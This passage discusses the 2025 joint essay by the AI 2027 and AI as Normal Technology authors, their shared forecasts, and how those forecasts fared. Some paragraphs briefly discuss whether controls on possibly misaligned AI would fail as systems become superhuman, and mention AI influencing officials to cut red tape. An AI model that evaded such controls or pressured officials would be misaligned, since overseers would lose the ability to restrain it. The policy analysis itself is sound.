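The institute could test these predictions before 2030 by asking the 22 participants for their current estimates and comparing these with their 2023 estimates. If the sceptics now give 1% because of the break-ins, they were right about what would persuade them. If they still give 0.1%, the institute could ask whether they think the incidents fell short of the cruxes or whether they no longer find those cruxes convincing.

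## Opponents who wrote down what they agree on

The joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025 differs from the studies discussed so far because the opponents wrote it themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland came from the *AI 2027* team, and Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had written *AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, brought the group together and wrote the first draft from his conversations with the others. They then rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

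The discussion began in July 2025 at a workshop hosted by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Kapoor, Larsen and Carlini spent two days there trying to find near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised when they couldn't. Finding one would have been useful, because events could have settled it within a few years.

### The two theses

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predict that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. They expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation helps to build a better one. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, the AI Futures Project expects this process to start within two to ten years and to produce systems so capable that today's arguments about what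 AI can't do will no longer matter. Slow adoption by hospitals and courts makes little difference to this forecast, because the adopters that matter most are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military, and the companies can start using a new model as soon as they have it.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. They expect it to transform society, but slowly. Companies have to turn a capable model into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations then have to rearrange their work around them. The last stage can take decades. Factory owners who only replaced their steam engines with electric generators gained little, and it took about 40 years to develop factory layouts that took advantage of electricity. Since most benefits and risks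 arise when people put AI to use, Kapoor and Narayanan think society will have many chances to influence both, even if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

### Eleven points of agreement

Several of the points concern "strong AGI". The five define this as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. The table sorts the points by kind and lists the remaining disagreement under each.

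| Point (shortened) | Kind | What they still disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists | Conditional claim | Whether it might stop being normal somewhat earlier |
| Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | Conditional claim | Whether and when it will arrive |
| AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | Forecast | How much benchmark scores say about real work |
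| AI may still fail at simple tasks in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not exist before then | Forecast | Whether it will take five to ten years to fix such failures, or much longer |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Forecast | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
| Nobody has solved alignment, so research on it is worth funding | Policy, based on a judgment about current AI | Whether other controls would be enough without it |
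| AI must not control critical systems | Policy | Whether that could ever change |
| Developers should be transparent and accept independent audits | Policy | None stated |
| Governments need the expertise to follow AI | Policy | None stated |
| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Policy | None stated |
| Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it | Conditional claim and policy | Whether self-improvement would lead to rapid progress at all |

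The disagreement about alignment is probably the most important for safety policy. All five think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. Kapoor and Narayanan expect such restrictions to work, and wrote in September 2025 that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland agree about weaker systems, but they expect the restrictions to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. A government that trusted Kapoor and Narayanan's view could let companies build much more powerful systems before anyone had solved alignment.

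The *AI 2027* team fears AI more than its opponents do, but it is also more willing to put AI in charge of critical systems one day. In a footnote, the team says it may make sense to hand over important decisions once developers have rigorously shown that a system is safe. Narayanan has since rejected one version of that future. In a keynote published by AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he says that a world where AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be dystopian whether or not the systems were aligned. Both sides support the same ban, but the *AI 2027* team wants it until the technology improves, while the other side wants it partly because it thinks people should keep certain powers for themselves.

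### Was the dispute exaggerated?

People who knew only the titles *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* could easily have overestimated the disagreement about the next few years. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for strong AGI, but their median dates were later, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Larsen and Lifland. The word "normal" was misleading too. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the label of AI sceptics and point out that the second sentence of their original essay compared AI to electricity. Nobody surveyed readers about how large a gap they perceived, but some false polarization about the short term seems likely.

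The two sides still "(wildly!) disagree" about the long term, as they put it in a footnote to the essay. The two conditional claims do little to narrow that disagreement, because they follow almost directly from the definition of strong AGI. If AI can do virtually everything that people do, only better and more cheaply, it's hard to see how the economy could carry on as before. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this. They still expect their framework to hold, but they think it will have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI arrives within a decade.

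People who agree about what strong AGI would do can still disagree about how likely it is. Suppose two people both think the chance of a catastrophe is 30% if strong AGI arrives by 2035 and 1% if it doesn't. One thinks there is a 60% chance it will arrive by then, and the other thinks there is a 5% chance. By the same formula as for Anna and Ben, their overall estimates are 18.4% and about 2.5%. They could sign a long statement about what each future would be like, and the first person's estimate of the risk would still be about seven times the second's.

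Some of the shared forecasts are also worded so cautiously that people with very different beliefs could agree to them. None of the five would be "that surprised" if AI systems couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris in late 2029, but a person could say that whether they thought this outcome 25% or 80% likely. The forecasts also cover a period in which the two theories predict much the same thing. Kapoor and Narayanan doubted that strong AGI would arrive any time soon, while the *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely" that it would probably not come before 2029.

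The two sides do disagree about how fast AI is spreading now, which is observable, although this didn't produce conflicting near-term forecasts that the workshop could use. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions as evidence that AI is spreading exceptionally fast. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to claims of this sort with a survey by the American Medical Association. Most doctors surveyed used AI, but this included using it to transcribe notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Kapoor and Narayanan add that as more evidence comes out, each side seems to become more certain of its own interpretation.

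Two months before the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor warned in their guide that it's surprisingly hard to find a middle ground between the two positions. Each is a coherent account of how technology changes society, so someone who takes half of each may end up with contradictory beliefs. If they are wrong, they expect to be "wrong wholesale" rather than slightly wrong. They also thought that Scott Alexander, another member of the *AI 2027* team, had misidentified the cruxes of the disagreement. Alexander considered recursive self-improvement a crux, but they had barely discussed it because they think the main obstacles to superintelligence lie outside the technology. For example, a new drug still needs clinical trials no matter how quickly a computer designs it.

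The guide doesn't contradict the essay. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor announced that a joint statement was coming and wrote that finding policies both sides can support matters more than agreeing on beliefs. So the public dispute probably exaggerated the two teams' disagreement about the years to 2029 and about what governments should do first, but it didn't exaggerate their disagreement about the decades after that.

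### The shared forecasts a year later

The forecast about benchmarks looks accurate so far. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues report in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that AI has reached top scores on many prominent benchmarks within two years and is close to doing so on some of their replacements.

There is also support for the forecast that AI would remain unreliable. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues had an agent build a breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, but it lost track of the login details it had been given and made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that the accuracy of leading models had risen sharply over about two years, while their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. (Reliability here includes whether an agent succeeds at the same task every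 time and can tell when it has failed.)

The forecast about science looks less secure. All five expected that AI systems would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026. The forecast could still come true on a strict reading, because a human took part and a proof needs no laboratory.

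The forecast about strong AGI has changed the most, because one side is now less confident in it. By the time of the joint essay, the *AI 2027* team's medians had moved later, to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. But by April, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

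The largest change came on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. A closer match to strong AGI is AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, and they give that a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. A year earlier, the earliest median of the three was Kokotajlo's, at 2030.

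Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. But METR's estimate covers only one company, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the total speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

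Kapoor and Narayanan have different evidence. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for language model use, and extra computing power for experiments. The human researchers who had spent months on the same questions then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. They clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested ideas on small, unsuitable datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, responded to criticism mainly by adding caveats, and left more than half of the money unspent.

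The test covered only two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them, and the main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have overtaken. Its result doesn't conflict with METR's estimate, because an agent that can't complete a good research project alone could still save a great deal of time for researchers who choose its questions and check its work. The two sides disagree about how long people will be needed to do this. One reader of the joint essay had asked whether AI would still be a normal technology if it did 60% to 70% of the tasks in AI research but people still supplied the creative ideas.

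### What Kapoor and Narayanan say now

Also on 10 November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative, but still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than the technology does. One of STABL's main projects will be to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement.

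Their emphasis has changed since 2025, when they thought the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement and hardly wrote about it. They had already admitted that recursive self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. In his keynote, Narayanan argued that even if a company achieved it within a year, neither human-like AI nor superintelligence would automatically result. AI may get much better at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program run faster, without becoming much more creative.

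An AI system that could replace the best AI researchers would settle only part of the dispute. The *AI 2027* team would expect a rapid jump in abilities, after which AI would help overcome obstacles elsewhere, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. Kapoor and Narayanan would expect hospitals, courts and factories to keep changing slowly. The two or three years after the system arrives would therefore be a better test of the two views than its arrival date.

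At the end of the joint essay, the group said it was developing metrics to show which of the two futures was coming. A year later, they don't seem to have published any together. Kapoor and Narayanan's side has CRUX, a project that gives agents long, messy tasks such as the app and the research papers. Its 17 founding members have a range of expectations about AI, but none signed *AI 2027*. The *AI 2027* team measures progress against its own scenario. Each side can therefore cite a respectable measure that supports its view, a problem that joint metrics might have solved.

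### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

People can agree on a decision without agreeing on the principle behind it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, one person may want to protect an endangered species because they believe nature has value in itself, and another because the species might yield a medicine. Both can support the same law and never settle which reason is right. Sunstein developed the idea in the 1990s to explain how judges with different moral theories can agree on a ruling.

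In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy. Researchers worried about present harms and those worried about the long-term future often seemed to belong to rival communities. Stix and Maas argued that the two groups could work together on selected policies that served both, while still disagreeing about which problems mattered most.

The joint essay's policies fit this description. An independent audit could reassure Kokotajlo that a company isn't secretly automating its research, and give Narayanan evidence about how AI performs outside the laboratory. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that even the easy policies will be hard to put into practice, and that if governments can't manage those, they have little hope of managing more radical ones.

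Such agreements are most likely to break down when someone has to choose between items on the list. The five all want to fund alignment research, but a minister with a fixed budget would also have to decide how much to spend on protecting hospitals and power grids from attack. Kapoor and colleagues want that kind of resilience to become central, with alignment as only one of many defences. The *AI 2027* team thinks alignment is extremely important for strong AGI because it expects the other defences to fail. To divide the budget, the minister would need to know which of them is right about control.

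Agreements can also break down when the facts change and the two sides' different reasons no longer lead to the same action. Suppose an audit that both sides wanted finds that a company is close to automating all of its research. Kokotajlo would probably call for the company to stop, while Narayanan would look for ways to prepare everyone else.

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues responded to METR's estimate by calling on companies to pause or greatly slow the development of the most advanced AI, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. In a post the same day, Kapoor and colleagues criticised people who treat slowing AI down as the main way to keep society safe. In their view, these people and the heads of AI companies both assume that superintelligence will sweep aside every institution in its way.
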